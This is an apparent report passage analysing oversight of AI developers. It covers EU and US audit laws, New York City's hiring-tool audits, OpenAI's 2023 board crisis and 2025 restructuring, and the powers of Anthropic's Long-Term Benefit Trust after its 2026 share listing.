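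The European Union relies less on auditors hired by the company. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand the access they need. It can also restrict a model's sale in Europe and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to arrange outside evaluations of their riskiest models, unless they look for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one.

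| | Who chooses the outside examiner? | Who pays? | What does somebody examine? | Who sees the result? | What can follow a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | The company | Whether the company's controls work as intended | A committee of the company's board | No formal penalty |
| Illinois SB 315 | The company | The company | Whether the company complied | The Act has rules on reporting and publication | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
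| New York's RAISE Act | No outside audit | Not applicable | The company assesses itself | The state receives incident reports, and the public sees the framework | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| California's SB 53 | No outside audit | Not applicable | The company assesses itself | The state receives incident reports, and the public sees the framework | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
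| EU AI Act | The Commission | The Commission | The model, when the Commission decides to evaluate it | The Commission | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, and limits on sale |

The Commission's power to choose its own experts comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. One weakness is that the Commission decides case by case whether to evaluate a model, while the Illinois Act requires an annual audit even when nobody suspects a problem. Ideally, a law would require regular audits by someone the company did not pick.

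Illinois may also have trouble finding auditors. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the Act requires an audit by a profession that does not exist. Since the skills are spread across small specialist groups, Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists for each part. Deciding what counts as passing may be harder. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that there is little agreement even about the main risks.

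### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has tried to regulate AI through audits that companies buy. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tools.

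For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates the tool's selection rate, which is the share of people it selects, and divides it by the rate for the group with the highest one. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law does not set a passing score, so an employer can post a bad result and keep using the tool.

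For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for these audits on the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5% of the total, and notices to applicants from 13.

Wright and colleagues could not tell how many of the others had broken the law. The law covers a tool only if it largely replaces or outweighs human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer that posts nothing may be ignoring the law, but it also may not have such a tool or may have decided that its tool doesn't count. Nearly every audit that employers did post showed ratios above 0.8. Perhaps most of the tools were fair, but employers with worse results could also have stopped using the tool or decided that the law did not apply to them.

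Enforcement did little to resolve the doubt. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, which applicants can hardly make about software they don't know exists, and it received two in two years. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's work. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's helpline about such complaints did not reach the right place.

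Illinois has avoided the most obvious of these faults. Officials can establish a developer's revenue much more easily than how far an employer relies on a piece of software, and so few developers are large enough to be covered that officials can ask each one for its audit. They would notice a missing report, but a weak one would be harder to spot because a developer could still influence which models the auditor examined and how closely. The attorney general's office would need someone with the skill to question a favourable report, or the money to pay for a second opinion. In New York City, the 17 possible violations came to light only because a second set of officials checked the same companies.

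## OpenAI's board from 2023 to 2026

An audit is only useful if somebody can act on its findings. The White House accord gives that job to a committee of each company's board, and few boards have had more formal power to do it than OpenAI's had in 2023. Its directors had no fiduciary duty to investors and could dismiss the chief executive. They dismissed him in November 2023, but five days later he had his job back and most of them were leaving the board.

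### A company its investors did not control

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit whose directors chose their own successors. By 2019 the directors had realised that donations would not pay for their plans, so they moved the work into a new for-profit company and took $1 billion from Microsoft. According to Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), the nonprofit's directors controlled the company, and apparently their only obligation was to the nonprofit's mission. That mission was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most things people can) that is safe and benefits everyone.

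Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their money, and any profit above that cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI warned them that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft eventually committed up to $13 billion and held 49% of the company, but it had no seat on the board.

The board's design addressed motivated blindness directly. Only a minority of the directors could have a financial interest in the company, so most of them would lose no money by stopping something dangerous. But nearly everyone whose help they would need to carry out that decision had money at stake.

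### Five days in November 2023

The board had six members. Altman was chief executive, Brockman chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist. The others were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley of the RAND Corporation; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive.

On 17 November the board dismissed Altman in a video call that Brockman did not attend. It announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did.

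OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One of them replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". This was a defensible reading of OpenAI's documents, since the company had warned investors that they could lose their whole investment.

On 19 November the board appointed a new interim chief executive and told staff that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. The next day 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever signed it, although he had helped to remove Altman.

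On 22 November 2023, the board gave in to pressure to reinstate Altman as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

### What witnesses later said under oath

The fullest account of the board's reasons came out in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland. Musk, who now runs a rival AI company, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the nonprofit's mission in order to enrich insiders.

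*Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than any single event. The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he wrote the board a memo in 2023 describing a "consistent pattern of lying". According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

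Futurism reported that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the usual safety procedure, when they had not. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her complaint that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". Altman rejected these descriptions and told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

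The four witnesses broadly agree, and two of them had signed the letter demanding Altman's return. But those two, Sutskever and Murati, now run competing companies, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats in the dispute. Sutskever's memo is better evidence than anyone's later recollection because he wrote it before the dismissal. The jury ruled against Musk on his claims on 18 May, but it did not decide whether the board had been right about Altman.

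David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. If Altman had misled colleagues about a safety review, Schizer said, the board could not accept that even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's lawyers had paid Schizer at least $300,000, but his point is hard to dispute, because a board that cannot believe its chief executive has little basis for judging whether the company's models are safe.

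### Why legal power was not enough

The directors could dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make the staff stay. A threat by staff to resign together is normally weak, because each person risks unemployment. Microsoft's offer of jobs removed most of that risk. As more people signed, staying also looked worse, since a company that had lost most of its engineers might not survive. The directors couldn't tell how many signatories were bluffing, and finding out would have meant risking the company's collapse.

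Employees also owned shares. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) notes that the dismissal came during a tender offer that gave them a chance to sell some. If OpenAI had collapsed, their shares could have become worthless. The original design kept most directors free of this conflict of interest, but not the employees they depended on.

That does not show that the employees signed for the money. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she had signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Sutskever said he had signed to keep the company from being destroyed. In 2025 Campbell and 11 other former employees supported nonprofit control in a filing in Musk's case. One of them, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that he had a large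 part of his life savings in OpenAI shares and stood to lose a lot if Musk won.

People on both sides of Altman's firing in November 2023 may have been sincere about safety. The directors thought safety required removing him, while at least some of the staff thought it required keeping OpenAI together. Knowing that everyone meant well would not have helped an outsider predict who would win or judge which side was right.

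Microsoft had influence without a vote because it supplied much of OpenAI's money and computing power. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* (2026) quotes a 2022 email in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that spending so much without having "control of destiny" made no sense. During the crisis, Microsoft could offer OpenAI's staff jobs and the chips to carry on their work, while the board had nothing comparable to offer.

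The directors also lacked information. McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. The board reportedly learned of ChatGPT's 2022 release only afterward. Boeing's directors had also depended on executives for information, but unlike them, OpenAI's directors noticed the problem.

Finally, the board explained itself badly. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal. The staff had only a weekend to decide what they thought, and the directors gave them conclusions without the evidence. McCauley said the board heard that Altman and Brockman were meanwhile calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The directors may have kept quiet to protect the executives who had complained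 to them. Publishing some of the evidence might have changed some employees' minds, but nobody can know whether it would have changed enough of them.

The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, proposes that AI workers elect a second board with a veto over major decisions, because they understand the technology best. OpenAI's staff informally exercised something like this veto in 2023, when they sided with Altman against the board. A workers' board would probably have sided with him too, but the directors would have had to make their case to it before acting.

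### The October 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up control and become a minority shareholder. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise nonprofits and could have sued to stop the plan. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). After the two offices intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

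OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the three arrangements. It was written by a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers who had campaigned against the first plan.

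| | Before the restructuring | Proposal of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the company? | The nonprofit's board | Not the nonprofit, which would hold a minority of shares | The Foundation appoints the directors and has approval rights over safety decisions |
| When does the mission outrank profit? | Always | Never. At best, directors would balance the two | Only on safety and security |
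| Does the nonprofit decide what happens to AGI? | Yes | No | Only through its powers over directors and safety |
| What is the nonprofit's financial stake? | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profit above the cap | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus more shares if the company's value grows tenfold within 15 years |

The Foundation's strongest tool is its Safety and Security Committee, which can demand safeguards or halt the release of a model, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The company's directors must not consider shareholders' interests when deciding safety and security questions. On other matters they must balance profit against the mission, but the law gives them almost no guidance on how to do so.

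The attorneys general also wanted someone on the committee who did not help run the business. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires senior managers to be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter, and OpenAI to report publicly on its mission at least once a year. The Foundation must also give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a change to the company's mission.

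The main weakness is that all of the Foundation's eight directors except Kolter, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. If the Foundation wanted to replace that board, those seven would be voting on their own seats. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The November 2023 board did try, but it failed, so his point largely stands. A second director had to leave the company's board within a year of the restructuring, but in April 2026 Kolter was still the only one serving just the Foundation.

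Not For Private Gain calls the result much better than the first plan but worse than the original design. It questions whether a committee of part-time directors without its own staff and experts can oversee a company with thousands of employees. It also warns that the Foundation's right to extra shares could reward the committee for approving releases quickly.

Investors gained a little power. Holders of two-thirds of the shares outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any 12 months. Microsoft held 27% of the company after the restructuring, or about 36% of the shares outside the Foundation. If votes are proportional to ownership, the other investors have just under the two-thirds required, so they would need Microsoft's agreement to remove a director. The Foundation could then fill any empty seat with someone of its choice.

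The new structure fixes some of the problems from 2023. Kolter should be better informed than the old board was, and directors under pressure can now cite a legal duty to put safety first. But employees still own shares, with no cap on the returns, and the attorneys general cannot stop engineers from leaving.

### Can guardians defeat their own purpose?

A mission guardian is a body that lacks the usual financial stake in a company but can overrule or replace its directors to protect its stated purpose. Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, because investors, founders and staff with shares all pressure them to hold back. Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard, argue that guardians can also do too much, harming both investors and the mission. They find only three companies whose guardians can override investors for a mission that conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI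 and Anthropic.

When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an unusual board. Nine of the 11 directors would choose their own successors and protect the brand and its social mission, while Unilever ran the business. The two sides avoided an open fight for about 20 years. The board says it persuaded Unilever not to close a Vermont factory that the local economy depended on.

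In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced, at its board's insistence, that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value, although it had also reported disappointing results. The licensee sued, and in 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and in the West Bank, where the directors had wanted sales to end. Unilever separated from its ice cream business in 2025, and the new owner changed the rules for directors. By early 2026 all the independent directors had gone and were challenging the changes in court.

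Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly wiped out the investors, Altman stayed, and Sutskever and Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the most safety-minded researchers, eventually left to start competing companies. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the directors had achieved the opposite of what they wanted, though he was not calling them bad people or saying that they "did the wrong thing".

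Two failures are not much evidence. Ben & Jerry's guardians served for about 25 years and OpenAI's have served for nearly eight, so there have been two crises in roughly 33 years of guardianship. If crises occur at random at a constant rate, that record is compatible with anything from one every five years to one every 130 years, approximately. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that they have only two cases, and Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes they describe.

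The same facts also support a different lesson, that guardians need more power or more allies. In both cases the guardians lost because somebody else controlled what they needed. Unilever could give away the Israeli business over the objections of Ben & Jerry's board, and OpenAI's staff could leave. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), an article in a Washington University law journal, blames the Ben & Jerry's dispute on a parent company that nobody could hold in check, and concludes that the law should protect social missions more strongly.

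It is also hard to show that the 2023 board made OpenAI less safe. Some safety-minded staff would probably have left anyway, as Anthropic's founders had done before the crisis. Campbell testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced, which supports Fried and Reiter. But the old directors would have gained little by staying if they could not trust what Altman told them. Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist in 2024 that AI companies should not govern themselves.

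Fried and Reiter doubt that directors who answered to investors would have caused either crisis. They are probably right, but directors who avoid a fight with management can still fail to prevent harm. Boeing's directors answered to investors and hardly discussed safety before two planes crashed. The two crises better support a narrower warning that guardians who use a drastic power before winning over the people they depend on can lose that power.

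Even Fried and Reiter do not expect another such crisis at OpenAI soon. The directors are new, rivals have caught up, and engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. (At Anthropic, investors can also remove the guardians by a large enough vote.) The older danger, that OpenAI's guardians will do too little, is more likely for now. Fried also suspects that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 terms if those terms made it harder to sell shares to the public.

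### What the safety committee did in 2026

OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 and its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra seem to fall within the Safety and Security Committee's powers. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its review of the Hugging Face attack.

Little else about the committee's role is public. Outsiders do not know whether the committee ordered the cancellation, approved it or was only told about it. They also do not know whether the committee knew about the employees' warnings before the July attack, or whether it has ever overruled the company's managers.

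These gaps make OpenAI's conduct harder to interpret. Managers may have cancelled the model on their own, which would be evidence of their good intentions, but those intentions could weaken or the managers could leave. If the committee forced them to cancel it, the decision is evidence that the check works even when managers would prefer to go ahead.

The committee's exact powers are also unclear. The attorneys general refer to a board resolution of 15 September 2024 that defines these powers, and in November 2025 Not For Private Gain called on OpenAI to publish it. Six months later Fried and Reiter still described the powers as undisclosed. The attorneys general may know more from their regular meetings with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain wanted them to require that the committee's reasons for each important decision be written down at the time.

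## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect the company's mission, is separate from the company's board, whereas most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board they are supposed to oversee. The Trust has places for five trustees, who are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic and who choose four of its seven directors. The founders effectively choose the other three. Anthropic described this arrangement in more detail when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, so it is possible to work out who would win some of the more likely disputes.

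### What the trustees can do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's for-profit company now is. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed before the share sale, gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly so that humanity benefits in the long run. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) describes the filing as giving the company "wiggle room" on that purpose, so the choice of directors matters a great deal.

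*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) presents the trust as Anthropic's main addition to the standard legal form. The trust holds a special share, called Class T, whose one important right is to elect and remove four directors. The share pays no dividends and carries no vote on ordinary shareholder matters.

The trustees can't stop a model release themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the S-1 gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the board and the company's leaders, and replace directors who disappoint them. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block major decisions. Under the published rules, it seems able to do so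 only indirectly, through the directors it picks.

The trustees also need to know what the company is planning. In October 2026 a LessWrong user reviewed Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the legal document that sets out shareholders' rights. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that the company had to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. This presumably gave the trust time to act through its directors. An ordinary product launch does not obviously require notice, so the trustees may depend on directors and managers to tell them about one.

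### A majority that took three years

Anthropic created the Class T stock in 2023, when it closed a funding round. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust's power would grow in stages as time passed and the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years.

The trust appointed its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in 2024. It appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025 and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, in February 2026. On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. His appointment gave the trust's appointees four of the seven board seats, about a year before the deadline. They did not yet have a majority in February, when Anthropic withdrew its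 promise to pause training.

The trust's choices lost their board majority again in May, when Kreps resigned and left them with three of the six remaining directors. The seat was still empty in late October. The certificate in force at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break most ties, so his side would have won most votes that split evenly between the two groups. Nothing suggests that such a vote took place. But the trustees could have restored the majority by filling the seat, and loops thought they should "really get on" with it.

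The trust's membership has also changed considerably. The original five trustees included Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, who left in 2024 for a government job. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar, joined in January 2026 and had left by late October. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported the latest arrival on 21 October. At the time of the listing, one seat was vacant and the other trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health and chairs the trust; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank; and Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist.

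The S-1 lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of these four built a career in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The trustees' main job is to choose directors, which an experienced outsider can do well. It is harder to judge whether a director was right to approve a risky model, and the trustees may need help from the company's own staff to do so. The board's committee on safety and risk consists of Narasimhan and Liddell. They aren't AI researchers either, but Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines and should know how to question safety evidence.

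Apart from these appointments, outsiders know little about how the trustees have used their position. They reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of its Mythos model, which would have been advice rather than the use of a formal power. Crediting the trust with that decision would also require knowing whether Anthropic's managers had already made it. Anthropic described the trust as "providing a check" on how it develops and deploys AI when it announced Bernanke's appointment, but that check is hard to assess until the trustees and managers disagree.

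### Who votes for what after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company now has five classes of common stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that only one was for sale to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
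| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | The election and removal of four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |

The general vote elects three directors, and with 50.1% of it the founders can fill all three seats. Selling more Class A shares doesn't reduce their percentage. The founders wanted this protection because they own little of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* relays a report that Dario Amodei had only about 2%. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their votes generally follow those of the other voting shareholders, which would give public investors real power over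 those three seats.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. The trustees must first notify the nominating committee of Anthropic's board.

That committee also has some power over the trust's choice of directors. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, explains that one of the trust's four directors holds a "designated" seat. The committee can refuse to approve the trust's candidate for this seat, or refuse to let the trust remove the person in it "without cause", meaning without an allegation of misconduct. In either case, Anthropic's employees then decide by vote.

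Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on the nominating committee, which can resist the trust. Nasdaq's rules would normally keep a company executive off the committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, reports that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's control of the board makes it a "controlled company".

The founders' special share will disappear once most of them have left. The board will then divide into three groups of directors who serve three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats come up for election each year. Companies have long used staggered boards like this to slow hostile takeovers. The design could slow the trustees too, because in Delaware shareholders can usually remove a director from a staggered board only for cause, unless the company's certificate allows removal without it. Mowshowitz still expects the trust to run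 Anthropic at that point, since nobody else would have a comparable block of votes.

### If the trustees object to a model release

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, asks who can refuse when Anthropic's mission conflicts with its commercial interests. Suppose that all seven board seats are full and managers want to release a model the trustees consider too dangerous. The board approves the release by four votes to three, with support from the three directors whom the founders elected and one of the trust's four. The trustees cannot remove the founders' three directors, so they try to remove the trust's director who voted in favor.

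| Seat of the fourth supporter | Who decides on removal? | Who chooses the replacement? |
|---|---|---|
| One of the trust's three ordinary seats | The trustees | The trustees |
| Designated seat, with misconduct alleged | The trustees | The trustees, unless the committee objects and the employees vote |
| Designated seat, with no misconduct alleged | The trustees, unless the committee objects and the employees vote | The same |

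If the seat is an ordinary one, the trustees win by replacing the director with someone who opposes the release, which makes the board's vote four to three against. Their main problem is that managers could release the model before the trustees find a candidate.

The director in the designated seat would be much harder for the trustees to replace. Voting for a release that the trustees dislike is probably not misconduct, so the committee could refuse the removal and leave the decision to the employees. If the employees backed the director, the release would go ahead. Even if the trustees could prove misconduct and remove the director immediately, the committee could object to the replacement. The board would then be split three to three until the employees voted, and if the new charter kept the old rule on ties, Dario Amodei would decide.

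The trust can therefore be sure of only three seats in a serious dispute, the same number as the founders. The employees could choose the director with the deciding vote. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided against its board in 2023, and Anthropic's employees have similar reasons to keep their company growing. But they signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development at a higher rate than staff at any other company in Andrew Trask's tally, so they may not always support a release.

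The nominating committee might not object, depending on its other members. The trust's appointees make up most of a full board, and boards usually choose their own committees. A trust with four loyal directors could therefore perhaps change the committee before starting a dispute over the designated seat, but with only three it would be too late.

Even after winning a board vote, the directors would need managers to carry out their decision. If the managers refused, the directors' strongest response would be to dismiss the chief executive. When OpenAI's board did this in 2023, the chief executive was reinstated within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

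### If the founders want new trustees

Now suppose that the founders lose patience with the trustees and want to replace them. They have several possible routes:

1. They could call a shareholder vote. Their 50.1% would win it, but shareholders do not elect the trustees, so a general vote would achieve nothing.
2. They could wait for the trustees' terms to run out. That takes at most a year, but the trustees themselves decide whom to reappoint. The founders would need to persuade a majority of them.
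3. They could work through the nominating committee. It must receive advance notice of new trustees, which would give Daniela Amodei an early chance to object. However, a right to notice is not a right to refuse.
4. They could try to take away the Class T share's powers. Under the certificate in force in October, converting the share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several other classes. Delaware law also gives the holders of a class their own vote on amendments that damage its special rights. The board would have to propose the amendment first, and the trust elects most of the board.

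The trustees win on all four routes. The founders might have a fifth route, since Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust together. The trustees' own jobs are safe if this power covers only the designated seat, but if it goes further, their jobs depend on the employees, as the outcome of the dispute over the release did.

A promise in either of two other agreements could override what the certificate seems to allow. One is the trust agreement, which governs the trustees. The other is a voting agreement, which the trust appears to have joined and which loops thought might commit it to appointing directors in a particular way. Both were private when loops wrote on 7 October, and two weeks later the Wall Street Journal still described the rules governing the trust as undisclosed.

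The founders have three of the seven votes on the board, so they need to convince only one of the trust's directors to win a vote, and may not need to replace anyone. In an ordinary disagreement, that would be much easier and less damaging than attacking the trust.

### Can shareholders end the trust?

Reports before the listing often said that investors could abolish the trust or change its powers with 85% of the vote. Anthropic had described "failsafe" provisions that let sufficiently large majorities of shareholders make such changes without the trustees' consent. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, obtained the company's certificate of incorporation from the state of Delaware in 2024. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024), he found voting thresholds for changing the trust but thought most of the important questions remained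 open.

In the certificate that Anthropic adopted in September 2026, however, loops found nothing that would let other shareholders override the trust. The sources are probably describing different documents from different years, so the 85% rule should not be treated as a fact about the certificate just before the listing. The power may still exist in the trust agreement. loops presumed that the agreement gave a large majority some way to dissolve the trust, but nobody outside could check. KSL reports that the S-1 provides for a future in which the trust no longer holds the Class T stock, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if the stock passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions.

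If an 85% rule still exists somewhere, the listing has changed how it would work. If the rule refers to the general vote, the founders have a veto, because they hold 50.1% and public investors could not reach 85% without them. To reach 85% themselves, the founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes (34.9 ÷ 49.9). If the rule instead counts all shares, including those that normally have no vote, Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's biggest business partners, could together block the change by refusing to take part. Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner.

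### A restraint on the guardians or a way around them

Supporters of a shareholder override worry about guardians who answer to nobody. Jesse Fried, who thinks OpenAI's directors damaged safety when they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, told Fortune that OpenAI's present guardians are not "really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". If trustees knew that nearly all the shareholders together could remove them, they would have a reason to explain themselves and look for allies before doing anything drastic. A threshold as high as 85% would also protect them in smaller disputes, because some investors would probably support them or fail to vote.

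Critics answer that the override would be available when the trust was most needed. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post that Stein-Perlman wrote before obtaining the certificate, argues that the trust's whole purpose is to act against people with enormous financial incentives, which is difficult even with good rules. The people who drafted the agreement could also have left the trust powerless without meaning to. Some critics feared that an investor would take over by buying enough shares to reach the threshold, then install managers who cared only about profit and sell at a higher price.

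A shareholder vote reflects what a decision costs shareholders. They would unite against a foolish decision that wrecked the company, but also against a wise one that protected the public at great expense. The override would therefore be most useful against trustees who were harming everyone, including the mission, and most harmful when used against trustees who were doing their job at great expense to shareholders. For that reason, the critics seem to have the better argument, at least if the trust is supposed to matter in an emergency. Fried's concern is still a good reason for trustees to explain their decisions publicly, which they could do without giving investors a veto.

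The listing has made both sides' arguments somewhat out of date. While the founders keep their special share, an investor who bought every Class A share would still have less than half of the general vote and could not elect any director against the founders' wishes. The founders and employees are now the realistic check on the trustees. They understand the technology far better than a pension fund does, and many have worried about its dangers for years. But they run the company that the trust is supposed to check, and their wealth and life's work depend on that company.

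Lichtenberg names the New York Times Company as one model for Anthropic's shares. A family trust has elected most of that company's directors for decades, which shows that a trust can keep control of a listed company. The family, however, owns a valuable stake and has its name tied to the paper, so it has a reason to stay involved. Anthropic's trustees have no such stake. This removes a conflict of interest, but it leaves only their sense of duty and their reputations as reasons to start a long and unpleasant fight.

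Investors and suppliers can put pressure on Anthropic even if they have no votes. By Zinner's account, the company kept about $117 billion from the share sales but has roughly $900 billion in multiyear commitments, nearly all for computing. Google's remaining offer of $10 billion in financing comes with conditions, and AMD's payments depend on when its chips are delivered and put to use. Zinner found no evidence that suppliers had used their contracts to influence Anthropic's decisions. Still, if the trust wanted to delay a profitable model for a year, it would have to consider how the company would pay for its computing in the meantime.

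## Whistleblowing and the dismissals at OpenAI

Anthropic's trustees, OpenAI's safety committee and any outside auditor all depend on people inside the company for information. If managers leave something out, an employee may be the only person who can report it. Researchers have studied how often employees in other industries do this and the consequences they face. For AI companies, much of the evidence comes from two disputes at OpenAI, in 2024 and 2026, over what its staff may say to outsiders.

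### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 came to light. They started from shareholder lawsuits and removed those that judges had dismissed or companies had settled for small sums. They then read about 800 news articles per case to identify who had set off the scandal. This was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous as the whistleblower.

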